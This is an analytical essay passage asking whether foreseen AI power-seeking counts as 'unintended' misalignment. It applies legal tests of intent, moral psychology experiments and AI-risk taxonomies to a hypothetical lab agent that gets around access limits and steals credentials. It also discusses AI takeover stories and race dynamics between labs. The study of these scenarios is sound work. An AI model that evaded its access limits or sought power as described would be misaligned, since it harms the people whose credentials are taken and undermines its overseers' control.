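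The BGH's test is the best legal support for the lab's critics, because power-seeking is "unwelcome in itself" to the lab. The lab doesn't want its agent to take credentials, but it may have come to terms with that possibility to stay ahead of its rival. Regretting the thefts would not be a defense. Nor would pointing out that they don't help the lab's plan, since a crash didn't help H. win his race either.

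The lab's best reply is that it seriously trusted the agent to behave. A 20% estimate doesn't rule this out, since the lab thought it four times as likely that nothing would happen. How the lab acted on its estimate is better evidence of its attitude. If it limited the agent's access, watched its logins closely and was ready to shut it down, it can claim with some justification that it trusted there would be no thefts. It looks more like H. on the straight before the junction if it just recorded the estimate and launched on schedule.

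Some AI developers might also argue that they must have trusted that AI systems would not take over the world, because they would suffer along with everyone else if it happened. The BGH gave some weight to this kind of argument in 2018, but its 2020 judgment limits it to the particular events that the person had in mind. H. could trust that no lorry was coming while accepting a collision with a car. A developer may likewise trust that its agent won't take over the world while accepting that it may steal some passwords, which would put nobody at the lab in danger. Even a danger to the lab itself would not settle whether the developer accepted the risk. Akte Recht's *Mord im Straßenverkehr* (2019) discusses a driver in Hamburg whose murder conviction was the first of its kind that the BGH upheld. He had cared more about a chance to escape than about being sure to survive.

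Whether a lab accepted a risk also depends on when it learned of it. Suppose the lab publishes the agent's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it. If the lab discovers a week later that the agent is likely to steal credentials, it can't have accepted that risk when it released the agent. But if the agent runs only on the lab's own servers, the lab can still switch it off, and leaving it on is a new decision made with knowledge of the risk.

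Outcomes under this approach are hard to predict because they depend on how a court reads one person's state of mind. German judges still disagree about such cases. In *4 StR 441/25* (2026), the BGH ordered a new trial on at least part of a case from Gera, in which the lower court had sentenced a driver to life in prison for murder and taking part in an illegal race.

### The running case at 1%, 20% and 99%

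The tests give different answers for the lab, and some depend on the lab's estimate of the risk. The table assumes that the thefts earn the lab nothing.

| Test | 1% chance | 20% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman's plan test | Not intended | Not intended | Not intended |
| Bentham's oblique intention | Probably unintentional | Unclear | Obliquely intentional |
| Sidgwick's "certain or probable" | Not intended | Not intended, if "probable" means more likely than not | Intended |
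| US grades of fault | Reckless only if a 1% risk is substantial for a harm this serious | Reckless, if the risk was unjustifiable | Knowing, but not intentional |
| English virtual certainty | Not intended | Not intended | Probably intended |
| German conditional intent | Probably not, unless the lab would have accepted almost any risk | Depends on whether the lab came to terms with the thefts or trusted they would not happen | Almost certainly conditional intent |

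The entries for 99% are slightly uncertain because neither the American drafters nor the English judges put a number on "practically certain" or "virtual certainty". A jury might treat the remaining 1% as a real chance that no harm will occur. At 90%, Sidgwick would count the thefts as intended, but an English jury following *Woollin* should not, since something can be highly probable without being virtually certain.

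At 20%, only the German test could clearly make the thefts intended, and it would do so because of the lab's attitude, since 20% is far from certain. So for a developer with moderate fears, the claim that accepting a risk is a way of intending it rests mainly on conditional intent. Under most of the other tests, that level of risk suggests recklessness, a serious fault that doesn't require intent.

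Whether the lab is reckless also depends on whether the benefits of releasing the agent justify the 20% risk. A surgeon who performs an operation with a 20% risk of death is not reckless if the patient would almost certainly die without it. The lab would need to show that the benefits do justify the risk, and the people whose credentials are at stake may see those benefits very differently.

### When small risks add up

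A lab rarely releases only one system. Suppose it releases a new version of its agent every few weeks and estimates that each has a 2% chance of seeking power. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* versions will seek power is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 64% after 50 releases and about 98% after 200.

Each release, taken by itself, is reckless at most. Yet a director who approves a plan for 228 releases can be practically certain that some version will seek power, and under the *Model Penal Code* practical certainty counts as knowledge. Whether the lab is reckless or knowing seems to depend on whether we look at 228 decisions or one, even though the releases and the risks are the same.

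A good reason to look at the whole program is that the lab could otherwise get under any threshold by dividing its work into small enough steps, just as a factory could poison a river through many discharges that are each harmless on their own.

But adding up the risks can lead to implausible conclusions. A firm that digs enough tunnels can be practically certain that a worker will die, and a health service that vaccinates tens of millions of people can be practically certain that someone will have a severe reaction. Few people would class either with a man who blows up a passenger plane to collect the insurance on its cargo. The *Model Penal Code*'s definitions make the problem worse. Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable, but the definition of knowledge has no such condition. If we add up the tunnel firm's risks until it "knows" that someone will die, its good reasons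 for digging no longer affect its grade of fault, and it has to raise them separately as a defense.

It seems better to ask what the lab decided. If its directors approved the whole schedule and nobody will reconsider it, they should answer for its total risk. If people at the lab can really stop each release and sometimes do, each release is a separate decision. Even then, they can't reasonably ignore the previous 149 releases when deciding on the 150th. They can trust that this version will behave, because it has a 98% chance of doing so, but they can't trust that every version will.

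The calculation also relies heavily on the versions being independent of one another, which is doubtful for AI systems that share training methods and data. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lab's training method has a hidden flaw. If it does, each version has a 20% chance of seeking power, and if it doesn't, none of them will. Each release on its own still carries a 2% risk. But the chance that at least one of 50 versions will seek power is only about 10%, and it can't rise above 10% however many versions the lab releases, so the lab is no longer nearly certain that this will happen.

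If the shared flaw exists, the lab should expect about ten failures in 50 releases instead of one. The first failure would reveal the flaw, so the lab would then know that its next version had a 20% chance of seeking power. Releasing that version would be a very different decision from releasing the first one.

The releases may also belong to different companies. If ten labs each release five versions, each with an independent 2% risk of seeking power, a given lab has about a 10% chance that at least one of its own versions will do so, while the chance across all 50 is still 64%. Every lab can do this calculation, but none is nearly certain that its own agents will seek power. Under the reasoning the BGH applied to N., a lab that raced against the others would not be responsible for their failures as if they had all planned them together.

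### The developer who avoids finding out

The lab in the running case has at least estimated the risk, which a less scrupulous lab could avoid doing. Its engineers might suspect that the agent already looks for ways around its access limits, and its managers might cancel the test that would show whether it does, so that they can later say they did not know.

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person counts as knowing that a fact exists if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. This rule is aimed at what lawyers call willful blindness. For example, a courier who strongly suspects that there are drugs in a suitcase and takes care not to open it can't use the fact that he never looked as a defense.

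The *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), which include a version of the Code's definitions, set a stricter test for results than for existing circumstances. Awareness of a high probability is enough for a circumstance, but a person causes a *result* knowingly only if they are aware that it is practically certain.

In the lab's case, a tendency to get around access limits is a fact about the agent on the day of its release, while stealing credentials is something it would do later. If the managers thought it highly probable, when they cancelled the test, that the agent had this tendency, the rule would treat them as knowing that it did. They would not count as knowing that the agent would steal credentials unless they were practically certain of that. If they put the chance of the tendency at only 20%, the rule probably would not apply.

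Willful blindness is also a problem for Sidgwick's definition, which covers only the results that a person foresees. Suppose two labs release identical agents, each with a 90% chance of stealing credentials. One lab tested its agent thoroughly and knows the figure, while the other avoided testing and has formed no view. On Sidgwick's definition, only the lab that tested its agent intended the thefts, so the definition would give developers a reason to avoid learning about the risks.

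The other grades of fault partly correct this. Managers who cancel a test because they fear what it will show are already aware of a risk, so they may well be reckless. Managers who never considered the risk may be negligent, since they should have been aware of it. In both cases, the fault lies in how they dealt with the uncertainty, and nobody has to decide whether they intended the thefts.

This view is harder to apply to sincere optimists. The American rule does not apply to someone who believes that the suspected fact is false, and German law treats someone who seriously trusts that all will be well as negligent at most. A founder who sincerely thinks that warnings about power-seeking are overblown could benefit from both rules. A court can treat the danger of an act as evidence that the optimism was not genuine, but this is stronger evidence against a man who drives through a red light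 at 160 km/h than against the maker of a new kind of software, because experts disagree about how dangerous the software is.

### Knobe's chairman

Sidgwick thought his definition departed from ordinary speech. Joshua Knobe found that ordinary speech about harmful results may be closer to that definition than Sidgwick supposed.

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Knobe reported an experiment in which 78 people in a Manhattan park each read one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same except that the program *helps* the environment,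 and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it.

When the program harmed the environment, 82% of readers said the chairman harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap in a second experiment, about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill without caring whether the move puts them in danger or gets them out of it.

Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Many Labs 2 (Klein and colleagues 2018), which re-ran 28 psychology studies in many countries, found the same effect among thousands of participants, at least as large as in Knobe's original. But when Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) tested adults in eight cultures, the effect varied considerably. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu it was reversed, and people were more likely to call the helpful side effect intentional.

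A critic of the lab might take the 82% as evidence that accepting a known harm is a way of intending it. The usual objection is that people call the harm intentional because they already blame the chairman. If so, their answers can't also be a reason to blame him. A milder version of the objection is that saying the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, so people who think he deserves no excuse may say "intentionally" just to avoid giving him one.

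Blame probably isn't the whole explanation. In a later experiment, Knobe described a businessman in Nazi Germany who adopts a profitable plan knowing it will break a racial identification law. Most people said he broke the law intentionally, though they presumably didn't blame him for it. When the plan complied with the law instead, most said he did not comply intentionally. This suggests that people call a knowing violation of a norm intentional even when they reject the norm themselves.

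Neither explanation supports Sidgwick's definition. The chairman foresees the help to the environment just as clearly as the harm, so the definition would make both intended. Most people in the experiment disagreed about the help, so they did not treat foresight alone as enough to make an effect intended.

Knobe also did not ask quite the question that Carlsmith's definition raises. As Bratman pointed out, people can do something intentionally without intending it. In follow-up studies by Knobe and by the philosopher Hugh McCann, people were much less willing to say that harming the environment was the chairman's *intention* than to say that he harmed it intentionally. Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as "unintended", which could mean either "not intentional" or "not the intention".

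The chairman is also a poor match for the lab because he is certain of the harm and indifferent to it, while the lab thinks power-seeking is fairly unlikely and sincerely hopes to avoid it. In *The Folk Strike Back*, Phelan and Sarkissian (2008) asked readers about a city planner who goes ahead with a scheme to reduce pollution although he knows it will put people out of work. He feels terrible about the lost jobs but thinks cleaner air matters more. Most readers said he did not increase unemployment intentionally, even though he was as sure of the result as the chairman was. If people judge a reluctant developer in the same way, ordinary usage supports Carlsmith's choice of "unintended" more than the chairman experiment suggests.

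## The view that intended against unintended is the wrong division

Both answers so far focus on the lab's attitude to the thefts. Other writers think this is the wrong focus, because a bad outcome from AI usually depends on the choices of several parties, and people who sort outcomes by what one party intended tend to overlook the others.

### Bob's business AI

Carlsmith's footnote refers to a post that Katja Grace published in November 2020, after a conversation with him. Grace begins with three labels that people often give to AI disasters: misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome; misalignment, where the AI wanted it and its human creators did not; and accident, where nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error.

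She then describes Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His firm will thrive with it and struggle without it. He suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably won't hesitate, just as businesses don't hesitate to use gas vehicles even when their own people expect climate change to be a catastrophe. The systems' only real goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and they eventually spend all the resources in the universe on a host of thriving 21st-century firms.

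Grace argues that misalignment, misuse and accident each describe part of the story. The outcome satisfied the AI systems' strange values, which suggests misalignment. But it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse. The technology's makers, or legislators, may also have left the decision to Bob by mistake, which would make it an accident on their part. In her view, the technology created a bargain that gives Bob a great business, gives the AI the future, and leaves everyone else worse off. The bargain needs both parties, because an AI with better values would not have used the future this way, and the AI would not have had the chance if people like Bob had refused. She considers this a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, rather than a strange corner case.

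She stretches the term "misuse", because by her own definition a misuser wants the bad outcome. Bob only prefers a thriving firm with that outcome to a struggling firm without it. This is the package argument again, and Bratman's defenders would say Bob accepted the loss of the future without intending it.

Her main point doesn't depend on that word. She shows that a single label for the whole outcome will leave out somebody's contribution. But intention may still be the right thing to ask about for each contributor. If a fatal fire needed both an arsonist and a landlord who never repaired the alarms, we can still ask what each of them intended. Carlsmith's definition covers only the designers' intentions, not those of a customer like Bob.

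Many people are also in Bob's position. If one of them refuses the system, his firm suffers and the future changes little, so it may be more useful to ask why so many people face this choice.

### The structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observe in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts usually divide the risks of AI into misuse and accidents, where accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system malfunctioned. Policymakers then also focus their remedies on a single agent, trying to stop the malicious person or make the engineer more careful.

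Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a *structural* perspective, which examines the incentives and surroundings in which people make choices. It assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

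The usual labels are awkward here. The engineers did not want anybody to die, so "misuse" seems wrong. But they had set the car up to behave as it did when it failed to brake, so "unintended behavior" is an odd description too. The lab in the running case is in a slightly better position, because it never set its agent up to steal.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Dafoe wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, turns the structural perspective into a test. It calls a harm structural if the harm arises from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

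Whether the running case passes this test depends on how we describe the harm. If the harm is that this lab's agent took these companies' credentials, the lab could have prevented it by not releasing the agent, so the harm isn't structural. If the harm is that *some* developer's agent steals credentials, holding back the release might only have delayed it by three months, until the rival released a similar agent. Both descriptions can be accurate, but only the first describes the behavior we have to classify under Carlsmith's definition.

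It is therefore easier to combine the structural perspective with the earlier answers than to replace them with it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues for treating structure as a way of looking at risks, not as a separate category. On this view, accidents and misuse can both have structural causes. It makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. Someone can then believe both that the lab was reckless and that competition made recklessness likely.

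### "A known side-effect is not an accident"

The AI researcher David Krueger wants to drop the older labels more completely. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change", although *Clarifications*, which he recommends as a primer, advises against claims about proportions. He expects developers to release AI systems recklessly or negligently unless regulation prevents it, because other people bear much of the harm.

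Krueger argues that calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, and in some cases did. But "misuse" suggests that somebody intended harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Instead, he says, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit.

The usage Krueger dislikes was well established. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. Krueger grants that the distinction was probably a useful simplification in that paper. He later added to his post that he objects mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options.

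In a comment on the post on LessWrong, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what Krueger would call the difference between an AI killing everyone when the people who turned it on wanted that and an AI doing so when they didn't. Byrnes said that newcomers strongly tend to assume the people wanted it, because the alternative sounds like science fiction, and that they may go on assuming this even after he has corrected them 25 times. He therefore needed some way to say that nobody wanted the disaster.

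Krueger said of the first case, "A known side-effect is not an accident." This is plausible for a developer who is nearly certain of the harm, but the lab in the running case knows only of a 20% risk of a side effect. The sentence also fails to distinguish the release from the thefts. The release was deliberate, but whether the thefts were an accident depends on whether accidents have to be unexpected or only unplanned.

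Commenters disagreed about whether the word "accident" implies that no one foresaw the harm or was to blame for it. Olivier Coutu said that people in road safety are moving away from the word because it suggests that the driver did not see the crash coming and isn't at fault. Byrnes replied that President Carter named a commission after "the Accident at Three Mile Island", the American nuclear plant, and that its report assigned plenty of blame. Erich Grunewald noted that in aviation the word covers any incident that leads to a loss, even though everyone knows that some planes will crash.

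Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories. He imagined two countries whose AI systems fight a war on their generals' orders and together wipe out humanity. Both systems do only what their designers intended, and neither side is necessarily misusing its system. But he still defended a division between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does things they never wanted. He would call any bad outcome of the second kind an accident, however reckless the designers had been. The reluctant lab is easy to classify this way. The lab that profits from its agent's thefts is harder to classify, because it may not have specifically intended them but can hardly say it never wanted them.

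Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the terminology might be poor but the concepts were natural, because when an AI does something terrible, its developers either intended it or did not. He classed a would-be dictator's loss of control over his AI as an accident, since the dictator's aims no longer matter if he can't achieve them. The same reasoning applies to a lab that foresaw the danger, since an agent that has escaped control is equally hard to deal with either way.

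Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome, or merely that it was a known or predictable result of their actions. Carlsmith's footnote contains the same ambiguity, and nobody in the thread resolved it. A concept that is natural in clear cases can still leave a case like the lab's undecided.

Another commenter, Evan Murphy, suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Bensinger objected that researchers who don't *feel* reckless would conclude that the warning was not about them, and that the discussion would shift from the properties of the AI to the psychology of its developers. The first objection is about communication, since recklessness in law requires awareness of a risk, not a feeling of being reckless. The second is more serious for engineers, who have to find out why an agent steals and how to stop it. But regulators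 also have to influence the people who decide on releases, and what those people knew is highly relevant to that.

Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, heard "accident" and "structural" the other way around. To him, calling a product failure an accident invites blame, as when people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him as though no particular person or organization had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that blaming developers would lead people to think developers just need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

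Shah's concern has some support in his own team's later paper, which summarizes structural risks as those where "no single agent is at fault". A lab under competitive pressure could quote that in its defense. But developers may still have behaved unacceptably even if none of them could have removed the risk alone, just as drivers who speed because others do are still speeding.

### Critch and Russell's decision tree

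If the labels mainly serve to assign responsibility, it may be better to sort harms by responsibility directly. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms by whose actions led to them, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. Its decision tree covers harm on the scale of a whole society, so a few stolen logins would not qualify. Suppose that thousands of firms have adopted the lab's agent and that its thefts disrupt much of the economy. The lab would answer the tree's questions as follows.

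| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no | The lab's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Yes, the lab |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Yes |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | Yes, if a 20% chance is substantial |
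| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference | No |
| Are they primarily state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization (type 6, state weaponization, if yes) | Does not arise |

The lab's case is therefore one of "willful indifference". The tree is useful because it puts the question about foresight before the question about intention, so a harm that the creators foresaw but did not intend has its own type and doesn't have to count as an "accident" or "misuse".

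The name suits some developers better than others. Critch and Russell introduce the type with creators who are "unconcerned" about the moral consequences of their technology. Their example is a company whose automated testing system learns to attract users by getting them to create problems for one another that only the company's products can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. An outside audit then finds no fault because nobody can interpret the system. This company resembles the lab that profits from its agent's thefts, or Knobe's chairman, who did not care about the environment. A developer who fears power-seeking and has spent months trying to prevent it isn't indifferent in that sense.

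In their conclusion, however, Critch and Russell describe the same type as "willfully accepted side effects of other goals". This description fits the reluctant lab well, since a person can accept a side effect and still regret it. It is also closer to the questions in the tree, none of which is about how the creators felt.

The harsher name has some merit. If a lab's regret never leads it to delay a release, restrict the agent's access or give up revenue, the people whose credentials it puts at risk are no better off than if it did not care. Regret is worth distinguishing from indifference only if it changes what the lab does. A lab can reasonably object to the name if it has given something up to tighten its agent's permissions, but not if it has only expressed concern.

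Another weakness of the tree in this case is that it separates types 3 and 4 by what the creators expected. A lab that avoided testing its agent might therefore qualify for the milder type, "worse than expected", much as it escaped Sidgwick's definition of intention.

The first question also separates cases that may belong together. Because the lab is a unified group, the remaining questions in the tree concern only the lab and leave out competition. Critch and Russell discuss competition mainly under type 1, where they tell a story much like Bob's. Companies hand over more and more of their management to AI, and those that keep humans in charge can't match their competitors' prices. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live. They argue that such a case may have no well-defined "creator's intent", since different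 groups built the systems for different purposes. But each company still chose to automate, and some of its managers may have foreseen where this would lead. Classifying the case as type 1 implies that no one company is accountable for the whole result, but doesn't settle how far each is accountable for its own part.

### Classifications from 2025 and 2026

More recent classifications still disagree about foreseen harm. In *The AI Risk Repository* (2024; published in *Patterns* in March 2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They were able to code 1,480 of these by whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional and when it occurred. They define a risk as intentional if it comes from an "expected outcome" of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it comes from an unexpected one.

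This puts the line between intended and unintended almost where Sidgwick put it. If the lab thought the thefts were 90% likely, they were an expected outcome of its attempt to beat its rival, and the risk would count as intentional even though the lab wanted to avoid it. At 20%, the answer depends on what "expected" means. The classification also depends on whose goal matters. If the coders treat the agent as the cause, the thefts may be an expected outcome of the *agent's* pursuit of its goal, whatever the lab thought. The same thefts could therefore be "unintended" for Carlsmith and "intentional" in the repository, so it would be a mistake to use counts from one to support claims about the other.

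Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI behavior, and add that existing frameworks rarely explained these interactions. Their "Other" category, with 21% of the coded risks, includes these cases and ones whose cause was unclear. Grace's Bob would probably fall into that category, though Grace had argued six years earlier that his case was typical.

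Two other classifications stay closer to the division between intended and unintended. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as unintentional failures by developers who have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices, misuse as humans deliberately causing harm, and misalignment as the AI knowingly acting against the developer's intent. The lab's agent would count as misaligned if it knew that the lab did not want it to steal. If it caused the same damage without realizing it, after the lab had released it with known faults and little testing, the damage would fit none of the three categories. It would not be an accident because the lab did not follow reasonable safety practices.

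*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) matches types of risk with remedies, and reports that people often sort risks by intent into accidents and misuse. Its remedies for misuse include checking who the customers are and disrupting malicious users, while for unintentional risks it lists only better accountability and analysis of what caused a failure. Customer checks would do nothing about the lab's agent, and an analysis after the thefts might only confirm what the lab had already estimated. Better accountability is the only remedy on either list that could affect the decision to release.

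LaCroix's philosophy paper *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) focuses even less on the developer's intentions. It uses the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies what can go wrong when one party acts on another's behalf. LaCroix argues that misalignment can arise because a system has the wrong objectives, because people can't see or check what it is doing, or because it serves some people's interests at the expense of others'. He proposes asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs.

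In these terms, the agent's objectives are wrong whether or not the lab foresaw the thefts. The lab has also decided, on behalf of people whose credentials could be stolen, that an agent with a 20% chance of stealing is aligned *enough*. LaCroix's approach draws attention to this judgment, which the word "unintended" does not. But we would still need to know what the lab intended to compare it with a lab that had wanted the thefts.

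All of these schemes assume that someone at the lab had a view about the risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, arguing that AI organizations may drift toward failure through their own internal dynamics, without negligence or malice, even if they complete every safety process. For example, a lab might approve a version with a 5% risk, treat that as normal when nothing goes wrong, and reach 20% after several more releases without anyone having decided that 20% was acceptable. The paper draws this pattern from three past technological disasters. They can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster, because the paper's cases don't include organizations that drifted and recovered. Drift also doesn't excuse the lab in the running case, which wrote down its estimate before the release.

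### Carlsmith's fallback

Carlsmith has no rigorous way to tell problems with a system's objectives from other problems, so he suggests that we could, if necessary, stop talking about "alignment". We could focus instead on unintended behavior, "perhaps of a suitably agentic kind", or simply on catastrophic behavior, whatever its source.

The first option doesn't help with the lab, because it keeps the word that caused the trouble. The second removes the difficulty, because if the agent causes a catastrophe, we can call it one without first settling what the lab intended. But apart from the problems with "catastrophic" that he lists in his footnote, the second option would give up two things his argument needs.

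The difference between misaligned behavior and a failure of competence affects how people can respond. Carlsmith points out that contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. It also doesn't adapt when people try to contain it. An agent that seeks power might do both, so people would need different defenses against it. Carlsmith could keep this difference by limiting "catastrophic behavior" to systems that make and carry out plans.

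That limit would not save the third premise of his argument, which is that it will be much harder to build capable systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. The premise is about how hard it is for designers to get what they want. If it were about catastrophic behavior from any source, it would also cover a doomsday cult's obedient AI, whose designers got exactly what they wanted.

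## Whether competition makes the release a deliberate choice

Carlsmith's third premise also assumes that some misaligned systems will look attractive to deploy. This needs explaining, because failures usually cost companies money. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. He therefore examines why anyone would release a system that will seek power.

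### What goes into the decision

Carlsmith separates the decision-makers' beliefs about the system from what they expect to gain or lose. Their beliefs may be wrong, and how wrong depends on how much effort they put into testing, how closely the tests resemble real use, how familiar such problems are in the field, and whether the system deceives its testers. Competition can affect these beliefs too, since a lab in a hurry has less time to test.

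The possible benefits of release include profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery and cures for diseases. Two others depend directly on rivals: keeping up with a competitor and stopping someone else from releasing a comparable system first. Developers can get some of these benefits even if the system misbehaves. For example, a lab can earn a year's revenue before its agent steals anything, or expect to contain the thefts when they happen. The decision-makers have to weigh the benefits against lost sales, legal penalties, danger to themselves and their families, and harm to everyone else.

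They may not give that last item much weight. Carlsmith compares the problem to carbon emissions, where the people who emit suffer little of the harm, but he notes that a large enough AI failure could quickly kill the people who released the system. He doesn't think this risk would always stop them. People have risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery, and some might knowingly accept a real, though probably not overwhelming, risk of their own death.

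The number of developers matters because their judgments will differ. Carlsmith suggests an analogy with the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction to go to the bidder who most overvalues the prize. Suppose ten labs have similar agents, each with a true 20% chance of seeking power, and the labs' estimates of that chance range from 2% to 40%. The lab with the 2% estimate has the least reason to wait, so the first release may well come from a lab that sincerely expects nothing to go wrong. If a lab with a 30% estimate then releases its own agent to keep up, competition has led it to knowingly take a substantial risk that the agent will seek power.

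To show how strong the pressure could be, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimps live in a laboratory and solve problems in return for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning military strategies, but they don't care about being helpful, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food. If a pandemic broke out, there would be strong pressure to use them, and anyone who refused to use them at all would lose elections and markets to people who did. As people found more uses for the chimps, the chimps would get more opportunities to seize power.

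In Carlsmith's chimp story, the people who use the chimps know what they are like, and none of them wants the chimps to take over. This fits awkwardly with his remark just before it that the question isn't whether people will intentionally deploy systems that are "already blatantly failing to behave as they intend". But he later finds it plausible that nearly all reasonably cautious developers will at some point "know full well" that existing agents are prone to misaligned power-seeking in circumstances that could realistically arise. He expects people to use such agents anyway, which would put pressure on the cautious developers to do the same.

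Both claims can be true. Nobody gains by releasing a system that fails blatantly in testing, because it is useless. The chimps do excellent work in the laboratory, but their keepers know they have a tendency that appears only under some conditions. The lab in the running case knows the same kind of thing about its agent.

The later passage does make footnote 53 more important, however. If most cautious developers will know about the danger, knowing deployment could be a common way for power-seeking systems to reach the world, rather than a marginal case. How to classify much of the behavior that worries Carlsmith would then depend on the footnote.

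### A game with two labs

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how competition could lead a lab to release a system it fears. Labs A and B each have a finished agent and must decide whether to deploy it or hold it back, without knowing what the other will do. A lab that deploys alone takes the whole market, worth 10, and its rival gets nothing. If both deploy or both hold, each gets 5. Each deployment adds an independent 5% chance of a disaster, in which each lab loses 40 no matter which one caused it.

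If A deploys alone, it can expect 10 minus 5% of 40, which is 8. B gets nothing from the market but faces the same risk, so it can expect −2. If both deploy, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Each lab then loses 3.9 on average and is left with 1.1, assuming that a second disaster would add no further loss.

| | B holds | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
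| A deploys | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 1.1, B gets 1.1 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by deploying whether B holds (8 against 5) or deploys (1.1 against −2). The same is true for B, so both deploy and end up with 1.1 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had held.

A worse disaster would change the answer. If B holds, deploying gains A 5 and adds 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so deploying is better for A as long as its loss from a disaster would be less than 100. If B deploys, A still gains 5 by deploying but adds only 4.75 points to the chance of disaster, because B's agent would sometimes have caused one anyway. Deploying is then better for A unless its loss would be more than about 105. Above that, holding is better whatever B does. Between 100 and 105, each lab does best by matching the other, so A would hold if it could trust B to hold.

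At the 20% risk in the running case, the two thresholds fall to 25 and about 31, so a lab that stood to lose 40 would hold. If the lab in the running case is acting sensibly in its own interest when it releases, it must stand to lose little from the thefts compared with the market it could win. This is plausible, because most of the harm falls on the people whose credentials the agent takes. The table leaves out their losses, so the labs' best choices would stay the same even if outsiders lost 4,000 in each disaster.

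80,000 Hours explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers.

A disaster makes both labs worse off in every cell where it can happen. If the risk fell to zero, a lab that deployed alone would get 10 instead of 8, and two labs that both deployed would get 5 each instead of 1.1. A deploys because it is competing for the market, and it would have an even better reason to deploy if its agent were safe. The agent's misbehavior isn't a means to anything, so by Bratman's tests A doesn't intend the disaster, even though it deploys deliberately and knows the odds.

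This conclusion depends on the 10 being a reward for reaching customers first. If customers preferred A's agent *because* it got around access limits, part of the 10 would come from the misbehavior, and A would be like the lab that profits from its agent's thefts.

A can still choose to hold, although in this game its payoff is about 3 lower if it holds than if it deploys, whatever B does. A manager who says "we had to release it" means that waiting would have been worse for the company. Similarly, a shop that cuts its prices to match a competitor's does so deliberately, even if it resents having to.

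### Racing to the precipice

Real labs can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of this choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

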